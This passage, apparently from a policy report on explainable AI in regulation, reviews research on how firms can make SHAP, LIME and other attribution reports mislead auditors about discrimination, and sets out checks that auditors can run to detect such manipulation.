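Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiments in *SHLIME* before proposing to combine SHAP and LIME as a repair. They call their results "near identical" to the originals. LIME failed sharply once the F1 score passed 0.75, and SHAP declined gradually from about 0.5. But they used mostly the original code and only one of the three datasets, so their work confirms that the published code produces the published results and adds little independent evidence.

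*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) covered all three datasets in ten trials, five against SHAP and five against LIME. In nine trials, the sensitive feature ranked first in at most 4% of cases. In the other, which tested SHAP on COMPAS with two decoys, race ranked first in 35% of cases.

The table compares the two sets of SHAP results. The last column shows how often the sensitive feature ranked in the top three, based on adding up the rankings that Rawal and colleagues report.

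| Dataset and number of decoys | Sensitive feature first, Slack and colleagues | Sensitive feature first, Rawal and colleagues | Sensitive feature in top three, Rawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one | 16% | 2% | 77% |
| COMPAS, two | 33% | 35% | 71% |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0% | 4% | 54% |
| Communities and Crime, two | 29% | 1% | 38% |
| German Credit, one | 15% | 0% | 45% |

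The re-run casts some doubt on the finding that two decoys fool SHAP less often than one. Both teams found this on COMPAS. On Communities and Crime, adding the second decoy made SHAP more reliable in the original work but slightly less reliable in the re-run. Rawal and colleagues say they followed the original set-up exactly, and they do not explain the difference. An auditor shouldn't count on SHAP being more reliable against a more complicated decoy.

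The last column is more encouraging, because the altered models usually pushed the sensitive feature out of first place without removing it from SHAP's report. In the one-decoy COMPAS trial, an auditor who read only SHAP's top feature for each defendant would almost never see race, but one who read the top three would see it in about three-quarters of cases. Reading the top three helps less with LIME, which ranked the sensitive feature that high in at most 2% of cases in the German Credit and Communities and Crime trials.

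Rawal and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they are promoting a rival method that does not use artificial records. Even so, their LIME results closely match the original ones.

### Changing the outputs instead of the model

A firm, or a company that resells its model, might also alter the outputs after the model produces them. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) studied someone who can see each person's score and protected attribute but has no access to the model's internals. This person ranks everyone by score and swaps some people who are close together in the ranking. The set of scores stays the same, but some people have a score the model gave to someone else.

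The experiments used 520 patient records from Bangladesh, a fifth of them held out for testing, and the German Credit dataset. On the patient data, with a simple model predicting diabetes, the SHAP score for sex became effectively zero. The demographic-parity gap, the difference between the sexes in the share who get a positive result, fell from 0.47 to about zero. But the equal-odds gap, which compares how often the model is right and wrong about each sex, widened from 0.03 to 0.26. An auditor who calculated both gaps would notice that something had gone wrong.

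The results on German Credit were weaker. With a neural network, the demographic-parity gap started at only 0.06, and five of the six versions of the swapping made it larger. Khan and Khan present SHAP plots only for the diabetes data.

The meaning of the diabetes result depends on where the swap takes place. If patients receive the swapped scores, the system treats the sexes more equally in one respect but makes worse errors in another, so the SHAP result does not simply conceal an unchanged practice. If the swap appears only in the records sent to the auditor, the firm has falsified its evidence, and any method that relied on those records could fail. SHAP is poorly suited to both cases because its formula assumes that a person's output depends only on that person's record, while after the swap it also depends on chance and on who else is in the group.

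### Earlier work on heat maps

Researchers had already manipulated explanations of image classifiers, which is relevant because the draft Annex 22 mentions heat maps alongside SHAP and LIME. A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced the result. Many heat maps use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when each pixel changes slightly.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered three well-known image classifiers so that their heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as the border of the picture. The classifiers' first guess was correct about 2 percentage points less often, and the correct answer was among their first five guesses about 1 point less often. They also altered a model that predicted people's income so that race and sex no longer appeared in its explanation, with essentially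 no loss of accuracy.

Heo and colleagues tested one of the altered classifiers and found that its new heat map was false, because the classifier still used the regions highlighted in the old map rather than the border. They disturbed pixels and watched its predictions. Disturbing the pixels that the old map highlighted did about as much damage to the altered model as to the original. Disturbing those that the new map highlighted did less damage than disturbing pixels at random.

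Heo and colleagues could not fully control the heat maps. In a harder test, they tried to swap the explanations for an elephant and a fire engine in images that contained both. This worked on about 95% of test images for one classifier with one type of heat map, but almost never for another classifier.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical reason for the weakness in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They proved that for any classifier, there is another that gives the same outputs on all real data but can have almost any chosen gradient-based explanation. The proof assumes that real data vary in far fewer ways than the input format allows, just as photographs vary in fewer ways than arbitrary arrangements of pixels. In their image experiments, the manipulation changed accuracy by about 0.2%.

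Their loan example needs only arithmetic. A bank scores applicants by the formula 0.9 × sex + 0.1 × income, where sex is 1 for men and −1 for women. It then adds a field for tax, which is always 0.4 × income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity without changing any decision. The formula becomes

0.9 × sex + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × tax

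A gradient explanation now gives income and tax enormous weight and sex almost none. SHAP would be wrong in the same way if it filled in missing values from a background sample. For an applicant whose income is one unit above average, income would score +400.1 and tax −400, while sex could score at most 1.8 in either direction. Anyone reading this formula would notice that the two huge terms cancel out, but they would be harder to see in a neural network.

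In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) modified an already trained model so that many popular attribution methods concealed its discriminatory use of a sensitive feature, with little change in accuracy. The problem therefore extends beyond one technique or one kind of data.

The theorem from Anders and colleagues covers only specific gradient-based methods, and the same paper proposes a modified explanation that resisted manipulation much better. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) overstate the theorem's scope in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They cite it as proof that no post-hoc method satisfying certain formal axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, and they call this kind of deception a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations.

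### Whether any firm has done this

None of these papers describes a real firm that altered a model to deceive an auditor. The firm in Slack and colleagues' work, the "lazy developer" in Heo and colleagues' work, and the bank with the tax field are all hypothetical. The papers were written to show that the deception is possible, and none includes a search for real cases.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that firms don't deceive auditors this way. A successful deception would produce a report that looked clean, and an outsider would probably learn of it only from an employee or by examining the model for other reasons. Firms have cheated on comparable tests in other industries. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Like the altered models, that software exploited a difference between test conditions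 and real use.

Building a model that makes SHAP and LIME report the wrong features takes skill, and it leaves evidence in the code that could turn a discrimination case into a fraud case. A firm may not need such a model, since it can also change an attribution report by choosing a convenient background sample. Deliberately altered models may therefore be rare even among firms that want a misleading report, but there is no good basis for estimating how common they are.

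### Misleading scores without intent

A firm can also file misleading scores unintentionally. Training adjusts a model to fit real records and may do little to determine how it behaves on other records. Anders and colleagues describe the directions in which real data never vary as "undetermined by training", and their manipulation exploits these directions.

The three-field lender's training data contain only the four real kinds of applicant, so a model can approve or refuse each of the four impossible records without making an error on the data. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 models that decide every real application the same way, including the honest first model and the altered one. Which of them the lender gets depends on the training method, and all 16 get the same score on accuracy tests that use real applicants.

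One of the 16 models never reads A. It approves an applicant when I and T differ, which among real applicants happens exactly when A = 1. A lender might arrive at this model in good faith after deleting A from its data. For the applicant (1,1,0), SHAP would give I and T 0.25 each. That would correctly describe which fields the model reads, but the model would still approve everyone with A = 1 and refuse everyone else.

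The bank's tax field can cause a milder version of the same problem. Weights of 0.3 on income and −0.5 on tax produce the same decisions as a weight of 0.1 on income alone, because tax is 40% of income and 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If training happened to produce the first pair, the bank would file SHAP scores in which paying tax appears to count against applicants. Many training methods penalise large weights, which would rule out numbers like 400.1, but they would still divide the credit between income and tax for reasons unrelated to lending.

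Rawal and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence from real data. In the first, they transformed a diabetes dataset so that age carried no information about who had the disease, then trained a simple model on it. SHAP and LIME both still gave age some importance, which Rawal and colleagues count as an error. This may partly be a disagreement about what "importance" means, because a model's output can respond to a change in the age field even if age is useless for predicting diabetes. An auditor who wants to know whether the model relies on age in practice could still be misled.

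The second concerns an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. Its journalists could not query Amazon's system, so they trained a model to imitate it and applied SHAP to the imitation. Rawal and colleagues trained several more imitations, with accuracies between 69% and 72%. SHAP ranked Amazon's ownership of the brand as the most important feature in all of them, but the order of the other features varied. Two imitations were the same type of model and were both 69% accurate, yet by a separate measure of importance, brand ownership accounted for 85% of the total in one and 26% in the other. The models did not make identical decisions, so each set of scores may be true of its own model. But nobody had tampered with any of them, and an auditor could have reached different conclusions about Amazon depending on which one was available.

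A false or misleading attribution report does not prove that a firm rigged its model, because the firm may have trusted misleading scores itself. A rule that prohibited only deliberate manipulation would not protect that firm's customers.

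## How the audited firm's choices can change an attribution report

A firm can also obtain a misleading attribution report without changing its model. The sample method rule given earlier specifies SHAP but not its settings, so whoever runs it chooses which records to explain, how to represent each feature, which background sample and SHAP variant to use, and how many samples to take. Under a rule that requires only feature scores, that person also chooses the method. Firms make all of these choices for innocent reasons too, so a self-serving choice is hard to spot in the finished report.

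### The records handed over

Any claim about the whole model is based on scores averaged over a set of records, so whoever picks the records influences the average. The impact ratio that New York City requires has the same weakness, because a lender can improve it by choosing which real records the auditor sees.

Suppose a lender approved 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. The impact ratio is 0.6, below the auditor's pass mark of 0.8. The auditor asks for the files of 100 women and 100 men. A random draw would contain about 30 approved women and 50 approved men, but roughly one draw in 25 would reach a ratio of 0.8 by chance. The lender can draw samples in private until one passes, then send in 36 approved women and 45 approved men. That sample would pass a two-sided test for randomness at the usual 5% level. If the auditor asks for 200 files of each sex, about one draw in 200 would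 reach 0.8, and a sample with that ratio would fail the same test.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) models this problem with three parties. The firm holds all the data and submits part of it. An auditor calculates the impact ratio on that part and passes the firm if the ratio is at least 0.8, a common threshold for disparate impact. A supervisory authority can obtain the whole dataset and test whether the submitted part is representative.

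The researchers trained a neural network on each of seven datasets. The true ratios ran from 0.30 to 0.69, so every model should have failed. They then simulated several ways a dishonest firm could manipulate the sample. Some techniques only change which records are included, by making favourable records more likely to be selected or by replacing some records with copies of others. Other techniques falsify the records by editing people's features, the recorded decision or the protected attribute.

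The supervisor had seven tests. Six of them check whether the sample is further from the full dataset than random samples of the same size usually are. They use three measures of distance:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how common each kind of record is in the two sets.
- Wasserstein distance is the amount of change needed to turn one set of records into the other.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many functions of the records.

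The researchers applied each measure twice, once to all the columns and once to only the protected attribute and the decision. The seventh test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares only the model's decisions. The table gives the highest ratio that any sample reached while passing all seven tests.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
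|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 census) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The firm could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected on three of the seven datasets, even when it had to submit a fifth of its data. On the income and travel-time data, the true ratio was already close to 0.7, so a small shift was enough. In the fraud data, only about 1% of outcomes were positive, so a few records determined the ratio. On the other four datasets, no sample came near 0.8 without failing at least one test.

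The tests detected falsified records more reliably than selectively chosen ones. On the employment, public-coverage and fraud data, the KL tests rejected every sample the researchers made by editing features or relabelling people. Editing and relabelling can create records that are not in the full dataset, which makes the KL divergence infinite. These techniques also keep the Wasserstein distance small, so a supervisor who relied only on that measure could miss the falsification. Dropping the two tests based on maximum mean discrepancy made almost no difference.

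These figures assume that the firm knows the supervisor's tests and tries 100 samples at each setting. Lafargue and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable. They recommend large samples and a combination of tests, and they advise auditors not to let the firm choose the sample freely.

A supervisor with the whole dataset can calculate the true ratio without any of these tests. The tests help establish whether the firm misled the auditor. The danger is greater in routine audits, where nobody outside the firm sees the full data.

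### How the features are encoded

Someone has to turn each record into numbers before a model can use it. Age can stay in years or become a range, such as "under 50". Suppose a lender's model adds one point for each year of age, and the background sample contains people aged 25, 45, 45 and 65. Their average age is 45, so SHAP gives a 25-year-old applicant −20 for age. The lender then keeps the model's formula but replaces every age under 50 with 45, the median of that group. The applicant now counts as 45 and the average rises to 50, so the score for age shrinks to −5.

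Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this effect on census data from Virginia. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and another whether a person had public health insurance. In their attack, the model stays fixed and the auditor runs SHAP on data that the firm has already prepared. For one person, grouping ages into 12 ranges of equal width moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. The researchers also searched for the range boundaries that pushed age furthest down the ranking. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

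They also checked how often the new scores still added up to the model's original decision. The scores did so for 89% to 97% of people after the search regrouped age, and for at least 98% after racial categories were merged. This check is lenient because it covers only the total, not how SHAP divides it among the features. Even so, an auditor who found that one explanation in ten added up to the wrong decision would have reason to ask about the data.

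A firm can produce the same effect in good faith. In separate experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the income model on each new encoding of age, as a developer might for ordinary reasons, and age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings of feature importance. The rankings are that long because the usual encoding splits a category such as race into several yes-or-no columns, each with its own score. A reader who doesn't add those scores together will underestimate the importance of race.

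The researchers offer no technical defence but recommend that audits cover data engineering as well as the model. An auditor would then need the raw records and the code that converts them.

### The background sample

SHAP compares each case with a background sample, so changing the sample can change the scores. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues imagine an audit in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022). The auditor has the model's outputs for everyone in a company's data and finds that men do better than women. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features associated with sex. To check, the auditor runs SHAP on the women, with the men as the background sample. The scores then add up to the gap between the two groups' average outputs, and the score for sex shows how much of that gap comes from the model's use of sex itself.

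Citing privacy, the company supplies only a subset of each group. It picks the women at random but samples the men using weights set by an algorithm. The algorithm sets these weights to shrink the score for sex while keeping the chosen men's outputs close to those of all the men. The auditor uses two statistical tests to compare the chosen men's outputs with the outputs already on file.

The researchers ran 46 of these attacks on four datasets, with 200 records from each group. The score for the sensitive feature typically fell by about 90% on the COMPAS data and a bank's marketing data, and by about half on Adult Income and Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests consistently missed the selection, although the auditor ran an unaltered copy of SHAP on an unaltered model.

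The attack depends on the effect of sex on the model's output varying from person to person. If a model subtracted 10 points from every woman's output, sex would score −10 whichever men were in the background. In a more complex model, the penalty may be large compared with some men and small compared with others, and the company picks the men for whom it is small. Most models that need SHAP are complex in this way.

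In this scenario, the auditor's tests compare only the model's outputs, because the company has withheld everyone's other features. An auditor with the full records could compare those features too, or draw the background sample without the company's help. Laberge and colleagues did not test their attack against an auditor with that much access.

### The SHAP variant and the number of samples

As the three-field example showed, SHAP can fill in missing features from any background record or only from real applicants who match the known values. The table shows the score of the protected attribute A for the applicant (1,1,0) under both calculations. It covers the lender's first model, which reads only A, and the model that makes the same decisions from I and T alone.

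| Model | Filled in from any record | Filled in from matching real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reads A directly | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Reads only I and T | 0 | 0.33 |

A lender that reads A directly would prefer the second calculation, and a lender that uses stand-ins for A would prefer the first. Both could truthfully tell a regulator that they had used SHAP. Leaving out one input can be enough to switch between the calculations. According to Laberge and colleagues, most methods in the SHAP software library fill in features from any record, but the library's program for tree models does not if the user supplies no background data.

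The more samples the program uses, the less chance affects the scores. With the lender's first model and the first calculation, A's score for this applicant is 1 minus the share of background records with A = 1. If the background sample is four random applicants, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four have A = 1, which gives A a score of 0. A lender could rerun the program until this happened. With 100 random applicants, the score falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 96% of the time, so rerunning gains the lender little.

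Larger samples do not stop deliberate selection. Laberge and colleagues also tried redrawing random background samples of 200 and keeping the one that most reduced the sensitive feature's score. In the same computing time, this reduced the score by less than their weighted selection did.

### Which of several methods to report

If a rule does not specify the attribution method, a firm can run several and file the result it likes best. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much the results differ between methods. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to eight models, trained on four datasets of tables, text and images. They ran the sampling methods until the scores settled, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so most of the disagreement they found is not noise.

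For a neural network trained on seven features of each COMPAS defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some of the defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

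Practitioners often meet this problem. Of 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described two explanations of a loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. An auditor who asked a firm to justify its choice of method would therefore have no accepted standard for judging the answer.

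*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes how a bank that favours one demographic group without justification could exploit this freedom. The bank could tell a refused applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, without disclosing that membership of that group would have done so too.

Having the firm run several methods and trusting the features on which they agree is less reliable when the firm also trains the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that developers control. This is meant to spare users conflicting explanations, but a firm could use the same technique to make its preferred explanation look well supported.

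### A simpler model in place of the real one

Some firms may offer a simple model that imitates the complex one, instead of a list of scores. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a firm can search for an imitation that looks fairer than the original. Their program builds rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules that a person can read. It looks for the list that minimises

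(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

Error is the share of cases in which the list disagrees with the real model. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The firm sets β based on how fair it wants the list to look, and λ based on how short it wants the list to be. The program produces 50 candidates at a time, and the firm picks one.

On the Adult Income data, the real model's unfairness was 0.13 among the people who had asked for an explanation. The best rule list had an unfairness of 0.058 and matched 91% of the model's decisions. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the real model and the least important in the rule list. On data about criminal defendants, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.08, but the rule list matched only 75% of the model's decisions, a mismatch an auditor could easily discover by comparing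 the two sets of decisions.

A match of 91% is harder to judge, because the remaining 9% can include many of the decisions in which the real model treated women worse.

The firm has even more freedom when it explains one decision at a time, because the imitation has to match only that decision. For every rejected woman the researchers examined in the Adult Income data, the program found a rule list that also rejected her and had zero unfairness among people similar to her. Each woman would receive an explanation that matched her result and showed no sign of discrimination.

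In that first study, the imitations matched the real model slightly less well on new people, which suggested that auditors might expose them by adding cases. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such imitations can carry over to people outside the original group, and even to other models. They expect detection to be difficult in practice, and propose instead calculating how much unfairness varies among all the imitations that closely match the model. If it varies widely, the firm could have picked an imitation that looks fairer than the model.

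### The case against post-hoc explanations in disputes

Bordt and colleagues argue against treating these as separate flaws to fix one at a time. They start with the purposes of the law, under which explanations should help people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. A false explanation serves none of these purposes. But there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. LIME, SHAP and methods that look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision are all plausible, and none is the mathematically correct one.

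In one illustration, four charts explain the same person's result from one model of the Adult Income data. Two charts use variants of SHAP, one uses LIME, and one uses a method based on reversing the decision. The charts differ markedly. The first of the 12 features contributed strongly under one variant of SHAP, while the ninth mattered most under the reversal method.

The variety of possible explanations does little harm when the parties cooperate, but in an adversarial setting the party that provides the explanation can choose the method, its parameters, the reference data and, through training, the exact shape of the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that this party can pick an explanation that nobody can successfully contest, without attacking any particular method. They also doubt that testing explanations would help. An examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent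 with the decision, and an examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They argue that if society is unwilling to give firms this discretion, it should forbid complex models for these decisions and favour ones that people can read.

The argument's weakest step is inferring that, because a decision has no single true reason, there is no explanation that a court could hold a firm to. The two SHAP calculations in the earlier table give different scores because they answer different questions. The first is which fields the model reads, and the second is what its decisions on real applicants reveal about A. Each question has a definite answer for a given model and population. A rule that specified which question firms must answer would remove much of the ambiguity, though it would still need a way to stop them from answering the other one.

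### What fixed settings would remove

A regulator could respond by fixing the settings and having the auditor run the method. Having the auditor run it is not enough unless the auditor also controls the inputs. In the studies of biased background samples and of encoding, the auditor ran SHAP, but the firm controlled the result through the data it supplied.

| Choice | What a rule could require | What the firm would still control |
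|---|---|---|
| Records | The auditor draws them at random from all decisions in a stated period | Whether the log of decisions is complete |
| Encoding | The firm supplies raw records and conversion code, and the auditor adds up the scores of split columns | The encoding on which it trained the model |
| Background sample | The auditor draws it from a stated population after the firm has fixed its model | Whether the underlying records are complete |
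| SHAP variant | The rule names one, or requires both | A model that suits the named variant |
| Number of samples | The auditor uses a stated minimum and reports repeated runs | Very little |
| Method | The auditor reports every method on a fixed list | A model that suits the listed methods |

These requirements would defeat most of the techniques in this section. A company could no longer hand-pick 200 men for the background, and a lender could not search for convenient age ranges after the audit had begun. The auditor would also explain the deployed model, so the company could not substitute an imitation that looks better. The burden is moderate where the auditor already has access to the firm's records. Where privacy or trade secrets limit that access, as in the scenario Laberge and colleagues describe, a rule would have to provide for a secure room or a trusted third party.

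The last column shows how the firm can still influence the report when the settings are fixed. The firm knows in advance exactly which calculation it will face, and it still builds the model. It could do what Slack and colleagues did and make the model behave differently on artificial records. Alternatively, a bank could train 50 models of similar accuracy, run the official calculation on each, and deploy the one with the lowest score for the protected attribute. That would be much harder to call fraud, because every record would be genuine and every setting correct. But the low score might reflect only how that model behaves on records that match no real applicant.

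## How an auditor can check whether an attribution report is true

An auditor can check an attribution report against the firm's actual decisions. The most useful checks involve real applicants, because SHAP and LIME scores go wrong mainly through the use of records that match no real applicant. The checks below are in the order an auditor would run them, since if an early one fails, the later ones may be pointless.

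### Confirming that the audited model is in use

The auditor first needs to confirm that the audited model is the one making the firm's decisions. The auditor can draw past decisions at random, run the model on the same applicants and compare the results. If the model's outputs differed from the firm's decisions for 1% of applicants, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such case 95% of the time. The comparison should use the decision each applicant received, for instance in a refusal letter, because a firm or reseller may change the model's outputs before applicants see them.

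An auditor who reruns decisions cannot distinguish between two models whose decisions match for every real applicant. The three-field lender has 16 such models to choose from, so it could use one on its customers and give the auditor another with more favorable SHAP scores. To rule this out, the auditor needs to compare the cryptographic hash of the submitted model with that of the model on the firm's live server. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The auditor repeats the comparison later in case the firm replaces the model after the audit. The comparison requires access to the server, and it does not check any code around the model, such as a filter that overrides some of its decisions.

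### Comparing decisions on real records

In the second check, the auditor draws a random sample of real decisions and compares the groups' approval rates, without using explanations. The altered three-field lender approves 100% of applicants with A = 1 and 0% of those with A = 0, and its treatment of impossible records cannot hide that gap. A firm that selects the sample could distort it, so the auditor should draw the sample or at least run the tests for selected samples described earlier.

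A gap in approval rates, like a low impact ratio, does not by itself prove that the model relies on the protected attribute. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications from group X and 1,000 from group Y, and more applicants in X than in Y have a high income. The first lender approves everyone with a high income. The second approves 60% of X and 30% of Y, regardless of income.

| Applicants | Number | Approved by the first lender | Approved by the second lender |
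|---|---|---|---|
| X, high income | 600 | 600 | 360 |
| X, low income | 400 | 0 | 240 |
| Y, high income | 300 | 300 | 90 |
| Y, low income | 700 | 0 | 210 |

Both lenders approve 600 people from X and 300 from Y, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5. They differ only within the income bands, where the first lender approves both groups at the same rate and the second approves people from X twice as often as people from Y.

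A lender can also discriminate while approving both groups at the same rate. A third lender might approve all 300 high earners from Y but only 300 of the 600 from X, and refuse everyone else. Both groups then have a 30% approval rate, but a high earner from X is half as likely to be approved as one from Y. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns more generally that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning.

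Comparing like with like requires deciding which features are legitimate reasons for a decision. In the three-field example, income is independent of A, and comparing applicants within each income band leaves the gap at 100% against 0%. The lender might insist that a fair comparison must also hold T constant, but that comparison is impossible because every real applicant with I = 1 and T = 0 has A = 1. The regulator therefore has to decide whether T is a legitimate reason for a lending decision, since statistics cannot settle that question.

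### Comparing realistic pairs

A more direct test is to change an applicant's protected attribute and see whether the decision changes. Changing only A for the approved applicant (1,1,0) gives the impossible record (0,1,0), which the altered model also approves. Changing A and T together gives (0,1,1), a record that a real applicant could have, and the model rejects it.

Changing both fields reverses the decision for all four kinds of applicant. Changing A alone reverses it only for the two kinds whose A and I differ, so an auditor who changed only A would find discrimination or miss it depending on which applicants were in the sample.

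The lender could object that T, not A, caused the reversal. The auditor can answer with pairs in which T differs but A does not. The model approves both (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), and it refuses both (0,0,0) and (0,1,1). Across all six pairs of real applicants, the decision differs exactly when A differs.

Even that does not establish that the model reads A, because the model described earlier, which reads only I and T, would give the same six results. Tests on real records can show that decisions vary with a protected attribute, but they cannot always show whether the model uses the attribute itself or a stand-in. The law often treats direct use of a protected attribute differently from a neutral rule with unequal effects, though the difference may not matter to the person refused a loan.

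With real data, an auditor rarely has a formula like the one that ties T to A and I. One option is to search for pairs of existing applicants who differ in the protected attribute but match on the features that the regulator accepts as legitimate. These pairs are realistic, but there may be few of them if the list of features is long. The auditor also needs many pairs to find rare discrimination. If it affected 5% of pairs, the auditor would need 59 randomly chosen pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

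The other option is to construct a plausible counterpart for each applicant, but then someone has to decide what changes along with the protected attribute. If a woman has a five-year career gap, for example, her male counterpart could have the same gap or a shorter one more typical of men. The first choice tests whether the model treats her differently from a man with her history, and the second also counts the effect of her longer gap.

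### Attribution methods with repairs

Group comparisons and paired tests work only for features that someone already suspects. Attribution scores can reveal a feature nobody thought of, such as the message headers that LIME revealed in the religion classifier, so an attribution method that a firm cannot easily fool would be useful.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) reviews three repairs that made Slack and colleagues' deception less effective by making the artificial records more like real ones. Neighborhood SHAP draws its background values from people similar to the applicant, though the paper notes that it is unclear whether this method keeps the mathematical properties that make SHAP attractive. EMaP changes records in ways meant to preserve the shape of the real data. CLIME lets an expert write rules that exclude unrealistic copies, but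 it works only on data with distinct categories.

In the three-field lender example, if an expert's rule limits LIME to copies in which T equals 1 exactly when A and I differ, only the four real records remain. The altered model's decisions match A on all four, so an unpenalised linear fit gives A a coefficient of 1 and the other fields 0. But the fit is the same for the model that reads only I and T, so the rule removes the deception along with any evidence about which fields the model reads.

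#### Detecting different treatment of artificial records

Carmichael and Scheirer propose a test for the deception itself. The auditor collects real records with the model's decisions, and also runs the model on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP would use. For each record, a program finds the 15 most similar real ones and calculates

normality = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

Here d_same is the distance to the farthest of those neighbours with the same decision, and d_other is the distance to the farthest with a different decision. A low value means the decision is inconsistent with decisions about similar real people. If artificial records tend to have lower values than real ones, the model may be treating the two kinds of record differently.

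The researchers tested this on the three datasets from the original attack. They reduced each comparison to one number, which should be higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one.

| Method under attack | Unaltered models | Altered models |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

With a suitable threshold, the test caught every altered model without flagging any unaltered ones. A fairly wide range of thresholds works for SHAP. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and the results on either side of that range had standard deviations of about 0.01 over ten trials, about as large as the range itself. The researchers knew which models were altered when they reported this range. An auditor facing a new model would have to choose the threshold in advance, and could easily choose the wrong one for LIME.

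A positive result does not prove bad faith. Suppose the test compares a model's decision on each impossible record with the majority decision among its neighbours, the real records that differ from it in a single field. The altered three-field model disagrees with the majority on two of the four impossible records. The model that reads only I and T disagrees on all four, although a lender could arrive at it innocently. Flagging both models would be correct, because SHAP scores are unreliable for both, but the innocent lender would have the worse result.

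A second program uses the same measure to repair the explanation. It discards artificial records that score low on it and draws new ones until it has enough, then runs LIME or SHAP as usual. This generally brought the sensitive feature back to the top of the report. In one trial on Communities and Crime, with LIME and one decoy, race rose only to second place.

Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the firm does not know which attribution method the auditor uses or when the audit takes place. A rule that names SHAP and sets an annual date would break both assumptions. They did not test a firm that deceives only some of the time. In an appendix, they suggest mixing queries about different people in case the firm notices many similar queries in a row, but they report no experiment that tests this.

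#### Combining SHAP and LIME

Chauhan and colleagues propose a repair called SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy in finding race stayed above 0.8 until the altered model recognised artificial records with an F1 score of about 0.75, and then declined gradually. LIME alone stayed accurate to about the same point and then declined more sharply, so the gain is modest. The researchers used models built to fool LIME or SHAP, and they say a fair comparison would require a model built to fool SHLIME, which they did not attempt.

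Multiplying the two scores is a poor way to combine them, because a near-zero score from one fooled method can hide a feature that the other detects. For the altered three-field model, SHAP still gives A a score of 0.125, while LIME can give it about 0. The product is then about 0, so an auditor would learn more from SHAP alone. An auditor using both methods should compare the two reports and investigate any feature that either one ranks highly.

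#### Explaining recorded decisions

Rule of Thumb, from Rawal and colleagues, does without artificial records. It looks for the features that best predict the decisions a model has already made. A program goes through the recorded decisions, hides a random selection of features each time, and learns a contribution for each feature so that the visible ones add up to a good prediction:

C(x) ≈ F( Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G ), summed over the visible features j

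C(x) is the model's recorded output for person x, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the contribution of feature j, and G is the starting estimate when every feature is hidden. F converts the total into a probability when the output is a yes-or-no decision. The contributions are the scores.

The researchers applied Rule of Thumb to the ten altered models from their re-run of the original attack. On COMPAS with one decoy, SHAP ranked the decoy first in 90.9% of cases, while Rule of Thumb ranked race first in 100%. Rule of Thumb also ranked the sensitive feature first in every case in the other COMPAS trials and both German Credit trials. On Communities and Crime, it ranked that feature first in 89.5% to 91% of cases.

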